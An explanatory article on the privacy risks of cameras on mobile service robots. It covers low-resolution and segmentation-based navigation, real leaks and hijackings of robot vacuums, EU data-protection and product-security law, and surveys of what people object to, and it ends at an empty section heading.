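# Privacy risks from cameras on service robots, and methods for navigating with less visual exposure

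## How service robots see and navigate

Mobile service robots move around on their own to do useful work for people, such as vacuuming floors, carrying meals and parcels, greeting visitors, or fetching things for someone who cannot easily get up. Many navigate with cameras, which are cheap and capture much of a room at once. In a home or an office, however, cameras also record faces, computer screens, identity documents and belongings left on a bedroom floor. Engineers have therefore looked for ways for robots to navigate while recording less, or while keeping and sharing less of what they record.

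The international standards organization ISO (2021) defines a service robot in its robotics vocabulary as one that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment", in personal or professional use. The word "robot" implies a degree of autonomy, meaning that the machine acts on what it senses without a person intervening. In its *service robots* overview, the International Federation of Robotics includes everything from fully autonomous machines to ones that a person drives entirely from a distance. Remote drivers usually steer by watching the robot's camera feed.

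### From a camera frame to a movement

Huang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs*, tested a GreetingBot Mini, a commercial reception robot, on object-goal navigation, the task of finding and approaching an object that the user names only by class, such as a chair or a sofa. The camera captures a colour frame, and a buffer (working memory) holds it while the software processes it. To find out how little detail the robot needed, the researchers had the software first shrink each frame to 16×16 pixels. A neural network then produced a 384×384-pixel image in which every pixel had a class label, such as floor, chair or table. This labelling is called semantic segmentation. The network takes about 57 milliseconds per image on a laptop's graphics processor.

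The robot uses the labels to make a crude map that separates floor from everything else. It scans this map row by row from the bottom of the image upwards, finds the midpoint of the floor in each row, and joins the midpoints into a centreline. Points along that line serve as waypoints. The robot turns according to its horizontal offset from the nearest waypoint, drives forward, and repeats the process. At every waypoint it also spins through a full circle to look for the target, taking ten pictures, one every 36 degrees. Once the labels include the target, the robot turns in steps of 10 degrees until the object is in the middle of the image, advances 20 centimetres at a time, and stops when the object fills 40 per cent of the view. This thoroughness matters for privacy because the robot photographs its surroundings in every direction at every waypoint, then drives close to the target.

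Other robots keep a more lasting map. Nav2, a navigation framework in wide commercial use, builds a model of the surroundings from sensor data, plans a path through it and computes velocities for the motors. Nav2's *navigation2 with semantic segmentation* guide describes a set-up in which the software sorts class labels into traversable, intermediate and dangerous terrain and writes each into the map as a numerical penalty, so that the planner can steer around high-penalty areas. A setting controls how long an observation stays in the map. The camera frame may be deleted from memory almost at once while the map still holds some of what the frame showed about the room.

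The last step, upload, is optional, because a robot can do everything above on board. But many of the newest models for controlling robots are too large for that and run on remote servers. The camera stream then has to cross a network, where an attacker can intercept it (*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, 2026). A robot's maps and object lists can also leave it. Possible recipients include logging and debugging systems, third-party components and the pipelines that train future models (Xu and Ayday, *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, 2026).

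### Colour, depth and class labels

An ordinary colour image, or RGB image, stores red, green and blue values for each pixel. A depth image stores the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. It shows a laptop as two thin slabs, without the text on the screen, but it still shows the shape of a person. A segmentation image stores only the class of object at each pixel, so it can show that a person is sitting on the sofa without showing who. However, the software usually computes it from an RGB image in which the person's face was visible.

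Researchers score segmentation with mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, they divide the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions by the number in either, then average the results over all classes. For example, in an image of 100 pixels, 20 show a chair and 80 show floor. A network labels 15 pixels as chair, 10 of them correctly, and the rest as floor. The chair's intersection is 10 pixels and its union is 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, which gives 0.40. The floor's intersection is 75 pixels and its union is 80 + 85 − 75 = 90, which gives 0.83. The mIoU is about 0.62, even though the network labelled 85 of the 100 pixels correctly.

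The score is strict because small objects count as much as large ones. On a standard set of indoor photographs, the best network that Huang and colleagues tried on 384×384 images reached an mIoU of 0.42, and their own network reached 0.31 on 16×16 images. Neither figure directly measures how well a robot drives, because a robot that follows the floor depends mostly on the floor label, which a network can get right even if it confuses cabinets with shelves.

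### What each task needs to see

A draft of the robotics vocabulary, ISO (2025), describes navigation as including path planning, localization, mapping and providing the direction of travel. The definition does not specify a level of image detail for any of these tasks, which differ widely.

To avoid an obstacle, a robot needs the location and distance of its surfaces, but not the object's identity. Xu and Ayday tested this in simulated homes by removing object names from the data that the robot's perception software passed to the programs that plan and check its movements. Collision checking was perfect with exact shapes and scored 0.95 with coarser ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed collisions and false alarms. Route planning required even less information. The robot reached its goal in all 1,000 trials whether the planner had a map in metres, a rescaled map without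 absolute distances, or a network of connected points without coordinates.

To find a named object, a robot needs class labels, such as "chair" or "sofa", but it does not need to know whose chair it is. The labels do not have to leave the perception software. Xu and Ayday still measured a success rate of 99.5 per cent when that software identified the target itself and gave the planner only a region to drive to.

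Localization, which means working out the robot's position and orientation (its pose), is the demanding task. A robot can estimate its pose by counting wheel turns from a known starting point, but small errors add up, so it eventually has to correct its estimate by observing its surroundings. In visual localization, the robot compares its current image with a stored map. In SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), it builds the map while tracking its own position in it. The usual methods pick out small distinctive patches, such as the corner of a picture frame or a knot in a floorboard, and store each one's position with a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarizes its appearance. These methods depend on fine texture, which may well come from something private, such as a family photograph. Attackers can rebuild recognizable pictures from the stored points and descriptors, which researchers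 call an inversion attack. Some alternatives localize from segmentation instead. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites SegLoc as an example.

So most of the jobs can run on geometry or class labels, at least once something has extracted them. Xu and Ayday restricted only what the robot passed on, not what it perceived, so their results do not show that a poorer camera would be enough. Geometry can also identify a home. Given a strongly distorted copy of a metric map with no object names, their attack picked out the right home from 20 candidates 97 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. The distorted copies came from the same map rather than a second visit to the home, which probably makes the matching easier than it would be in practice.

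### How many pixels an object covers

Whether an image gives away a face or a letter depends first on how many pixels fall on it. At distance *d*, a camera with a horizontal field of view *θ* takes in a strip of the world 2·*d*·tan(*θ*/2) wide. If the image is *N* pixels across, an object of width *w* that faces the camera covers

p = N·w / (2·d·tan(θ/2))

pixels. An average face is about 16 centimetres wide. At 1 metre, in an image 384 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, the strip is 1.155 metres wide and the face covers 384 × 0.16 / 1.155, or about 53 pixels.

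According to Axis' *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2026), a camera maker's guide to the international video surveillance standard, a human viewer needs about 40 pixels across a face to characterize a person by type, gait and behaviour, 80 to verify someone they already know, and 240 to establish a stranger's identity with high certainty. The 53-pixel face falls between the first two levels. Since the pixel count doubles when the distance halves, the face reaches 80 pixels at about 67 centimetres, a normal distance for a robot that brings people things. A camera 1,920 pixels wide with the same lens would put 266 pixels on the face from a metre away. These levels are rules of thumb for people looking at a screen, and Axis warns that they do not apply to software, which may need fewer pixels.

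Printed text is harder to capture than a face. In the 384-pixel image, a letter 2 millimetres wide covers two-thirds of a pixel at 1 metre and about two pixels at 30 centimetres, too few to read at either distance. In the 1,920-pixel camera's image, the same letter covers eleven pixels at 30 centimetres.

A robot might be able to navigate with a tiny image because much of what it steers by is larger than what people want to hide. By the same formula, in a frame 16 pixels wide, a two-metre sofa 3 metres away spans nine pixels, while a face at that distance covers less than one. A charging cable on the floor is an exception. At 5 millimetres thick and 1 metre away, it covers less than a tenth of a pixel in the same frame, so the robot has to detect it some other way to avoid driving over it.

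### Privacy, and from whom

Camera images put informational privacy at stake, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Information Technology* describes as people's interest in controlling access to information about themselves. Rueben, Grimm and colleagues (2017), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy Constructs for Privacy-Sensitive Robotics*, distinguish it from physical privacy (over personal space and territory), psychological privacy (over thoughts and values) and social privacy (over contact with others). A robot that approaches a sick person who wants to be alone intrudes on their solitude even with its camera off, and an image filter can't prevent that. The taxonomy divides informational privacy into invasion, collection, processing and dissemination. Collection, processing and dissemination correspond fairly well to the capture, perception and upload of a camera frame.

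One philosophical account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats privacy as a relation between a person, a set of facts, and the particular people who should not know those facts. On that account, an image can only be private from someone specific, and a home robot's images might need to be kept private from at least five different parties.

The maker receives whatever the robot uploads and sets the policy for handling it. Contractors may also handle the images, for example to label them for training, and pictures from test vacuum cleaners have reached social media this way. An intruder may break into the robot, the network or the server. A remote operator sees the live picture as part of the job. Other members of the household may use the robot's app to view rooms they share with someone who never agreed to it. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) calls such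 people bystanders and warns that users of smart-home devices can in practice become joint controllers of other people's data.

A protection that works against one of these observers can be useless against another. Encrypting the upload stops someone tapping the network from reading it, but not the maker, who holds the key. Blurring faces before upload hides them from the maker and its contractors, but an intruder who has broken into the robot's system can see the frames before they are blurred. A flatmate may learn enough from a map that shows which rooms were occupied, without seeing any faces or decrypting anything.

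### Before or after the image exists

Methods for protecting people from a robot's camera fall into two groups, depending on whether a readable image ever exists. Capture-time protection prevents sensitive detail from being recorded, for example by using a sensor that has only 16×16 pixels or measures only depth. Post-capture protection starts with a readable image and removes or hides part of it. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, presents a method that detects and conceals sensitive objects in a robot's video and leaves the rest of the picture for the robot to use. This keeps far more detail for navigation, but the detector has to find every sensitive object, and the original frame stays in the buffer during detection. Huang and colleagues regard this period as an attack surface, because anyone who controls the device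 at that moment can copy the frame. Capture-time protection avoids this risk but loses detail that no later step can truly restore. Whether protection happens at capture depends on the hardware, not on how the final image looks. In one experiment, the GreetingBot Mini navigated on 16×16 images, but its camera took full-resolution frames that software then shrank, so a readable picture briefly existed.

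## What onboard cameras record and how it gets out

A robot's camera goes wherever the robot goes, while a security camera on a shelf records one room from one angle, and the people who live there can learn where it points. Reinhardt and Misra (2025) point out in *Towards Privacy-respecting Service Robots* that a robot may enter places where people would rather be alone, such as the bathroom. They compare service robots with older devices on twelve features that can threaten privacy, including cameras, microphones, mobility and use in public spaces. Service robots have all twelve, surveillance cameras have four, and smart speakers have three.

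### What movement adds

A camera on a mobile robot can cover more rooms than a fixed camera. The GreetingBot Mini takes ten pictures at each waypoint, so a search with five waypoints produces fifty. Recording as much with fixed cameras would require one in each room.

A camera's height also affects what it records. The camera on a robot vacuum sits about 10 centimetres above the floor. If it points straight ahead and has a vertical field of view of 60 degrees, the top edge of its picture at distance *d* is 0.10 + *d*·tan(30°) metres above the floor. The face of a seated adult, at about 1.2 metres, is in view only from at least 1.9 metres away. The face of a small child, at 0.6 metres, is in view from 0.9 metres. A letter lying flat on a table never appears, because the camera is below the tabletop. But the camera can see under beds and desks and into open bags, and it sees the body of someone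 sitting on a toilet from much lower than a security camera would.

How much private detail a robot's camera records also depends on how close the robot drives. To collect test images, Huang and colleagues drove the GreetingBot Mini towards faces, passports, credit cards and private chats in an office, a laboratory, a living room, a corridor and a classroom. The robot started more than 3 metres from the private item and stopped between 30 and 45 centimetres from it. On a bank card with raised numbers, the digits are about 3.6 millimetres apart. A camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view gives each digit two pixels from 3 metres away, which is too few to read, and twenty from 30 centimetres, which is enough to read clearly.

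Finally, the robot records the same rooms repeatedly. One picture of an empty bedroom reveals little, but pictures from every weekday morning for a month show when the occupant leaves for work. A stored map makes it easier to link recordings from different visits, since an attacker can recognize a home by its floor plan, as Xu and Ayday showed in their matching experiment.

### What a picture shows and what it suggests

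Some private information is visible in the picture, like a name on a passport, while the rest has to be inferred. Reinhardt and Misra note that an observer can use robot camera images to infer emotions and health from faces and gestures, aspects of personality from an untidy room, and tastes from the decoration. Face detection can count the people present, and online databases can then put names to them. Because people share living rooms, the camera gathers this information about flatmates and visitors as well as the owner. The table extends these examples to other things a robot is likely to pass.

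| In view | What an observer can see directly | What an observer might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Face or body | Identity, nudity | Emotions, health |
| Computer or phone screen | Messages, account names | Employer, relationships, debts |
| Passport, bank card or letter | Names, numbers, nationality | Travel plans, finances |
| Medicine or walking aid | Product name | Diagnosis or disability |
| Religious object, book or poster | Symbol or title | Religion, political views |
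| Furniture and decoration | Style and condition | Income, taste, tidiness |
| The same rooms over many days | Who is at home at the time | Routines, working hours, holidays |

Directly visible content is easier to protect than what can be inferred from an image, because a filter can search for faces or screens and cover them. Inferences can draw on ordinary objects that nobody would think to cover, such as a wheelchair ramp, a cot or a row of empty bottles, and a robot may have to recognize these objects to drive around them. A box of insulin shows that someone in the home probably has diabetes, and an envelope on the same shelf may show who. Wrong inferences can also do harm, for example if a guest's prayer mat is taken as evidence of the household's religion.

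*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Risks* (Kqiku, Bark and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the pervasive computing conference PerCom, infers the privacy risks of a photograph of a home's interior from the sensitivity of the objects in it. The approach suits robots because semantic segmentation already gives them a list of the objects in front of them. However, a company that receives only that list has much of what it needs to make the same inferences. An object-level score also has to account for combinations, because objects such as insulin and an envelope can reveal more together than separately.

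The data that a robot's perception software passes on may reveal private information even without images or object names. Xu and Ayday tested whether an attacker could use such data, without any images, to identify the type of room, detect private household objects, infer an unnamed object's category from its shape, and work out what the robot had been sent to fetch. They treat their results as a measure of what those particular attackers could learn, and a better attacker might learn more. Laser scanners do not remove the problem either. Reinhardt and Misra cite work that extracted facial expressions from three-dimensional point data, which many people regard as harmless.

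### People who label training images

A robot learns to recognize a sock or a power cable from thousands of pictures in which a person has outlined and named each object. Makers usually pay other companies to do this labeling, so strangers routinely look closely at pictures of homes during product development.

In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum photographed a woman on a toilet and a young child. iRobot sent the images to Scale AI, an American company that hires workers around the world to label data, and workers in Venezuela posted them in private groups on Facebook and the chat service Discord. According to Entrepreneur, they did so to collaborate on their work. MIT Technology Review uncovered the case in December 2022, as PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet That Was Shared* (2022) recounts. The magazine obtained 15 screenshots. iRobot had sent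 Scale AI more than two million images, according to HotHardware.

iRobot confirmed that the images came from its robots. It replied that these were special development machines with modified hardware and software that no customer had ever bought. The people who used them had agreed to send data, including video, and iRobot had paid them. Each machine had a bright green sticker announcing that it was recording, and iRobot had told participants to keep anything sensitive out of the rooms it would clean. The company also said that it was ending its relationship with the provider that had leaked the images.

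The reply is fair for ordinary customers, but it assumes the participants knew what they were agreeing to. In a follow-up article in January 2023, MIT Technology Review quoted testers who felt misled because they had not expected people outside the company to look at the pictures. A young child could not have given meaningful consent. The instruction to keep sensitive things out of the way is also hard to follow for someone using the bathroom.

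iRobot had a good reputation at the time. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas*, a consumer privacy review, recalls that Consumer Reports had rated the company's vacuums best for privacy and security in 2021. Mozilla had itself commissioned a security test of another Roomba, the i3, in 2022, and the testers found no problems. Such a test looks for ways to break into a robot. It could not have found this leak, because nobody broke in: iRobot chose to send the pictures out, and the failure came two steps further on.

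### Intruders

In May 2024, Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard his Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum making sounds like a broken-up radio signal. The Ecovacs app showed that a stranger was using the robot's live camera feed and remote control, according to *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (ABC News, Australia, 2024). He changed his password, but the robot soon started up again and shouted racist obscenities, so he moved it to the garage. Swenson told ABC News that he had thought about the camera catching him or his children undressed. On the same day, another X2 chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles, and five days later a third shouted slurs at its owners in El Paso. The total number of hijacked robots remained unclear, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. These owners found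 out only because the intruder chose to make the hijacking obvious, and someone who watched quietly might have gone unnoticed.

Ecovacs told ABC News that it had found no breach of its own systems. It blamed passwords that the intruder had obtained elsewhere and tried on Ecovacs accounts. A password should not have been enough, however, because the app also required a four-digit code before it showed the video. Security researchers had demonstrated in December 2023 that only the app checked this code, so someone who bypassed the app could skip it. ABC News had separately taken control of a nearby X2 over Bluetooth to prove that the model was insecure. Ecovacs promised X2 owners a security update for November 2024, almost a year after the researchers' demonstration.

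A flaw in the DJI Romo, a vacuum made by the Chinese drone company, let one user reach thousands of robots without attacking each account separately. In February 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new Romo with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and he extracted the security token that proved he owned it. In effect, the servers checked that he was a customer but not which robots were his. They accepted the token as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, Lichtenberg (2026) reports.

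Azdoufal could watch live video, listen through the microphones and see the cleaning routes and floor plans of other people's homes. During an exchange with a journalist, he was able to view that person's own vacuum, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. He did not exploit the access, and took his findings to the technology site The Verge, which contacted DJI. The company sent out automatic patches on 8 and 10 February. It told Popular Science that the issue was resolved, but DroneXL (2026) reported on 17 February that at least one vulnerability was still open. Others may have found the same opening before Azdoufal, and probably only DJI's server records could show whether they did.

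Vacuums from the American brand Shark had a similar weakness. James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, reported that an attacker who extracted the digital certificate from one Shark robot could use it to give commands to others served by the same regional group of Amazon data centres. The commands ran with root privileges, which means full control of the robot's software. They gave access to live camera feeds, stored maps and Wi-Fi passwords, which the robots kept unencrypted. A researcher had told the maker, SharkNinja, about the flaw in March, but the company had not patched it by 17 July, when James wrote. Mirchandani (2026), in *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*, put the number of affected devices in the millions. Unlike the DJI figure, which counts robots that actually answered, this figure counts all those an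 attacker could have reached.

In both 2026 cases, the weakness was largely in the cloud service, not in the individual robot. A company can fix its own servers overnight, but a single mistake there exposes every customer at once. Encrypting the connection between robot and server does not help, because the server itself sends the video to the wrong person.

Blurring faces on the robot would have hidden them from Azdoufal, who received only what the robots were sending to DJI. But an attacker with root access to a Shark vacuum could in principle switch the blurring off.

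### Storage on the maker's servers

Most images that leave a home are uploaded during the robot's normal operation, not through a leak or break-in. A robot vacuum may upload photographs of obstacles so its owner can identify them, video so the owner can check on a pet, and maps so the app can offer room-by-room cleaning. What else the manufacturer does with the data on its servers depends largely on its privacy policy.

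Ecovacs has trained AI models on photographs, videos and audio from its customers' homes, as Techdirt's *Robot Vacuums That Collect Photos, Videos And Audio Of Users* describes. Customers opted into this "product improvement" programme in the app. ABC News, which reported on the programme in October 2024, found that the privacy policy allowed the company to keep and use recordings even after customers deleted them in the app. Ecovacs responded that its robots anonymized the data before uploading it.

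It is hard to know how much that assurance is worth. A photograph with the account name removed may still show a face, a family portrait or the view from a window. IAPP warns that people in images and videos can remain identifiable even after the best anonymization. It recommends limiting how long a company keeps such data. Erasing recordings sooner leaves fewer to steal and requires no image analysis.

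A company's data policies can also change after it sells a robot. After iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, spoke of sharing maps with other technology firms, Techdirt warned in 2017 that the company might sell data about the size and layout of customers' homes. Angle then said that iRobot would not sell customer data, but its management or a future owner could break that promise. Customers don't have to rely on such a promise if the robot never uploads its map.

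An owner who accepts a robot's privacy policy usually does so for everyone else in the home. IAPP says that anyone who shares a space with an autonomous robot should be able to make informed decisions about their privacy, but a visitor who has never seen the app can hardly do that. Reinhardt and Misra suggest that people could store their privacy preferences on their phones, which would send them to nearby robots over a short-range wireless link. They also suggest that robots explain aloud, in plain language, what they collect, since many have no screen. Both are proposals for research, and the first would work only if robot makers agreed on a common format.

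### Remote operators

Some home robots send their video to a human operator because they cannot yet do the job alone. The best-known example is Neo, a humanoid robot that 1X began offering to households in October 2025. When Neo has not learned a chore, a 1X employee can put on a virtual-reality headset, look through the robot's cameras and move its arms. The recording can then help train the robot to do the chore by itself. Chief executive Bernt Børnich told the Wall Street Journal at the launch that customers had to accept this arrangement because the company could not improve the product without data from their homes.

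The remote operator is therefore part of the service, so a stranger can see into the kitchen without any technical flaw. 1X said that operators could connect only with the owner's approval, owners could mark areas as off limits, and the software could blur people. Red Hot Cyber, an Italian security site, says that many manufacturers promise such controls but that the technical details often remain unclear. One such detail is whether the blurring happens on the robot or on a server, where the company would still have the unblurred images.

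Remote operation combines two of the other routes, because the operator watches live and the company may keep the recording for training. The experience with the Roomba images suggests that a written rule against sharing is a weak safeguard when many people handle the pictures as part of their ordinary work. An operator also needs to see more detail than a robot does to cross a room. Someone loading a dishwasher remotely has to see the rim of each glass, so a method that lets a robot navigate with 16×16 pixels will not be enough.

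### What European law asks of makers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, which includes most pictures of an occupied home. Its main duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data. A robot maker that collects images on its servers for its own purposes is a controller. A labelling company that works on the maker's instructions is a "processor". The maker must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees of data protection and bind it by contract.

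Under Article 5's principle of data minimization, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. A maker therefore has to assess necessity separately for each purpose. A robot does not need images of faces to avoid a chair leg. An owner checking on a pet may need a clear picture, but that does not require the company to keep it for a year. Article 5 also limits how long a controller may store data and restricts its use for new purposes, and both rules directly affect training programmes.

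Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection principles into their systems, both when they design the processing and while it runs. By default, the system must process only the data necessary for each purpose. When choosing measures, a controller may take account of the state of the art, the cost and the risks, which gives research on privacy-preserving navigation some legal weight. When robots needed sharp colour images to navigate, a maker could argue that it had no alternative. That argument gets weaker as methods that use less detail become practical and cheap. Breaches of Article 25 carry fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are twice as high for breaches of the principles themselves, which are set out in Article 5.

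Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes data that reveal these things only indirectly. A photograph of a medicine cabinet could be covered if someone analyses it to infer a person's health, although the court has not decided a case about household robots.

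The GDPR does not apply to what a private person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", so the owner of a robot vacuum who looks at its video of the living room is normally exempt. In the 2014 Ryneš case, however, the Court of Justice decided that the exemption did not cover a home security camera because it also filmed the street. The same reasoning could apply to a robot that patrols a shared hallway. The robot's maker cannot rely on its customer's exemption, because the preamble to the GDPR states that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing.

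A manufacturer that sells a robot and never receives data from it may not be a controller under the GDPR, in which case Article 25 does not bind it. The GDPR's preamble only encourages manufacturers to take data protection into account. These companies are still subject to product law. Since August 2025, EU rules for radio equipment have required internet-connected wireless products to include safeguards for personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of products with digital elements, goes further and applies in stages.

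The reporting stage has been in force since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users. Similar duties apply to severe security incidents. The rules cover robots that were already on the market, as well as the manufacturer's cloud service if the product needs it to perform one of its functions.

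The duty to notify might not have changed much in the DJI and Shark cases. It depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, and the preamble excludes discoveries by good-faith researchers. SharkNinja would therefore not have had to notify anyone just because a researcher wrote to it in March. The Ecovacs hijackings would be more likely to trigger the duty, at least as a severe incident.

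The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to ship products with secure default settings, protect them against unauthorized access, and fix vulnerabilities without delay throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The Act also requires data minimization in the product itself, so a robot may process only the data that its intended purpose requires, even if the maker never receives it.

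## What people object to in robot cameras

European law limits what makers may collect, but people may set different limits on what a robot films in their own homes. Researchers have studied these limits with questionnaires and interviews, mostly about robots the participants had only read about or seen in pictures.

### Image type and resolution

Huang and colleagues surveyed 62 people online, recruited through social media and mailing lists. Their average age was 27, and 69 per cent were women. Two papers, from 2025 and 2026, report the survey, so the figures in both come from the same 62 people.

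When asked whether they would let a mobile service robot scan everything clearly in a private space, such as their room or office, 66 per cent of participants said no. The question did not mention anything the robot might do in return, which probably made it easier to refuse. Seventy-eight per cent felt uncomfortable about a robot taking clear pictures of private information, and most were also uncomfortable with it storing them.

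The participants then saw one scene as an RGB image, a depth image and a segmentation image, and could tick as many as they liked. About 77 per cent ticked RGB as a threat to privacy, and 67 per cent ticked depth as protective. Only 52 per cent ticked segmentation as protective, even though it removes the details of faces and text, perhaps because its sharp outlines make it look more like an ordinary picture.

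Most participants preferred a camera that captures little detail over software that blurs a sharp picture afterwards. This preference is consistent with the engineering argument for protecting privacy when the image is captured.

To find out how little detail people wanted, the researchers showed participants an AI-generated face and identity card at six resolutions, from 384×384 down to 8×8 pixels. For acceptable, basic protection, the most popular choice was 32×32, picked by 29.0 per cent of participants for one picture and 38.7 per cent for the other. For the stricter standard of ensuring privacy, it was 16×16, with 27.4 and 29.0 per cent. Each of these choices had only minority support, from between 17 and 24 people, and for one picture 16×16 led 32×32 on the stricter question by only three people.

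The most popular setting would not necessarily satisfy most people. A robot that records at 32×32 should satisfy someone who chose 64×64, but not someone who chose 8×8. On the stricter question, it would not satisfy the participants who chose 16×16, more than a quarter of the total, or those who chose 8×8.

### Who is watching, and why

The same picture can be harmless or intrusive depending on who sees it. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues, 2019) describes four online experiments first presented in 2017. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, watched short animations of a remotely operated two-armed robot in a home.

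In the first experiment, 64 people watched the same video of the robot opening a refrigerator, looking inside and closing it. About half had read that the operator was their sister, who wanted to see the remodelled kitchen. The others had read that the operator was a home appraiser they had never met. Only one paragraph of the text differed, but the first group was more comfortable by about 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large difference. Many in the second group called the appraiser "nosy".

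The fourth experiment dealt with privacy directly. A party guest who could not come in person toured the home through the robot, and 65 participants judged the visit twice, once with a close friend as the guest and once with a stranger. The stranger caused more concern on every measure, including worries about belongings, an untidy room and having time alone. When participants ranked the robot's actions, 45 found looking into a desk drawer the most worrying, 14 chose seeing a messy bedroom with underwear in it, four chose picking up a family photograph, and two chose making eye contact.

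Many privacy researchers explain such results with contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting. An image filter that processes only pixels cannot apply those norms, because the pixels are the same whether a sister or an appraiser is watching. A robot could instead send different versions to different people, such as a clear view to its owner and a blurred one to the maker's support staff.

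People's objections also depend on what the information is for. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 American adults about home robots in *Is it always watching?*. One woman would let a robot remind her to take pills or check her blood pressure, but did not want it to record any of that information. Seibo (2025) reported in *Robots gain guarded acceptance in elderly care if safety and trust align* that about 80 per cent of users in a Japanese survey would share vital data with healthcare professionals. The survey covered 4,890 people, including older adults, their families, caregivers and robot developers. The 80 per cent figure concerns health data, so it does not show that the same people would accept a camera in the bedroom.

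People may also compare the robot with a human helper. When Pew Research Center (2017) asked Americans about robot caregivers, one respondent said a robot would have let their mother stay at home and keep her privacy.

People seem to care more about being able to refuse disclosure of their data than about having its collection explained. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a social robot disclosed personal data. Participants found the disclosure much more appropriate if the user could approve or reject it, while information about data collection made little difference by itself. A navigating robot cannot ask permission for every camera frame, so its owner would have to choose what to allow in advance, by room or by recipient.

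### Rooms and movement

Windl, Leusmann and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots*, asked 90 people to rate their concern about 12 imaginary home assistants on a scale from 0 to 100. The descriptions combined four levels of movement, from stationary to roaming across all floors, with three levels of interaction, from passive sensing to handling objects. Concern rose with each level of movement and interaction, and movement had the larger effect. Participants said they could put a stationary device in the kitchen, or plan a fixed route that avoided private rooms. One wrote that "there is no safe place in the house" with a robot that could change floors.

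Only a few of the people Bell and colleagues interviewed worried about the robot's movement, even though the researchers had told them it could navigate and map a home. One of those few imagined it digging through her purse and looking at her credit cards. The results probably differ from those of Windl and colleagues because of the method. Windl and colleagues had each person rate 12 versions that differed in how they moved, which drew attention to movement, whereas Bell and colleagues' interviewees considered one robot and could talk about anything.

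Cameras cause more unease than most other sensors. In *Exploring home robot capabilities by medium fidelity prototyping* (2017), 21 people rated how much privacy they would feel at home with a robot that used each of several sensors. Higher scores meant more privacy, and the camera averaged 1.9, a microphone 3.1 and a breath sensor 4.6. Among the 90 people in the survey on movement, however, 22 mentioned the internet connection and 20 the camera. Those who mentioned the connection feared that the device would send what the camera captured to the maker or others. A better lens cover would not prevent this during normal use.

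### People who did not choose the robot

A robot can affect visitors' privacy by recording them, and it can also reveal its user's information to them. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), a paper on robot tutors, treats these as separate problems. A face filter might help with the first, but it wouldn't stop the robot from showing its user's messages to a visitor on its screen.

Most of Bell and colleagues' interviewees had little or no concern about buying a robot for themselves, but most had at least one privacy or security concern about a child using one. One mother thought the camera might catch her daughter getting changed. About half worried that a robot they shared with housemates would leak their data to the others, and a few worried mainly about making other people uncomfortable. These are adults' guesses about what children and housemates would mind.

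In *Our business, not the robot's*, Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024) gave parents and children at a science museum in Indiana booklets of situations involving Haru, a tabletop robot. They analysed the answers of six families with children aged 7 to 11. The children said yes to the robot more often than their parents did. When each family then had to agree on an answer, they usually settled on the parents' original one, especially in the bedroom scenarios. No family would let the robot tell a toy company what a child wanted.

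In one conversation, a mother was willing to let the robot detect that a football needed putting away. She changed her mind when she heard that it would use a camera, because she did not want it to take pictures of the room, and her son then agreed. Such explanations did not significantly change the families' answers overall, and six families are too few to say how common her reaction is. Still, the example suggests that people can approve of a function without realizing that it involves photographs.

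Some bystanders cannot tell that a robot is there. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of people with visual impairments, describes their worries that robots, particularly drones, might be recording them. One participant found it distressing "that somebody else is watching you when you can't be watching them". A spoken announcement could alert him to a camera in a way that a recording light would not.

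Companies give visitors little help. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* examined English-language privacy policies from major smart-home brands and found that those mentioning bystanders usually did so in obscure disclaimers that tried to make the device owner responsible. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found a similar lack of attention to guests, flatmates and domestic workers. It recommends guest modes, a way to suspend recording during visits, and a way for bystanders to request deletion. Of these, a domestic worker may most need the ability to request deletion, since objecting to an employer's robot in person could put the job at risk.

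### What people say and what they buy

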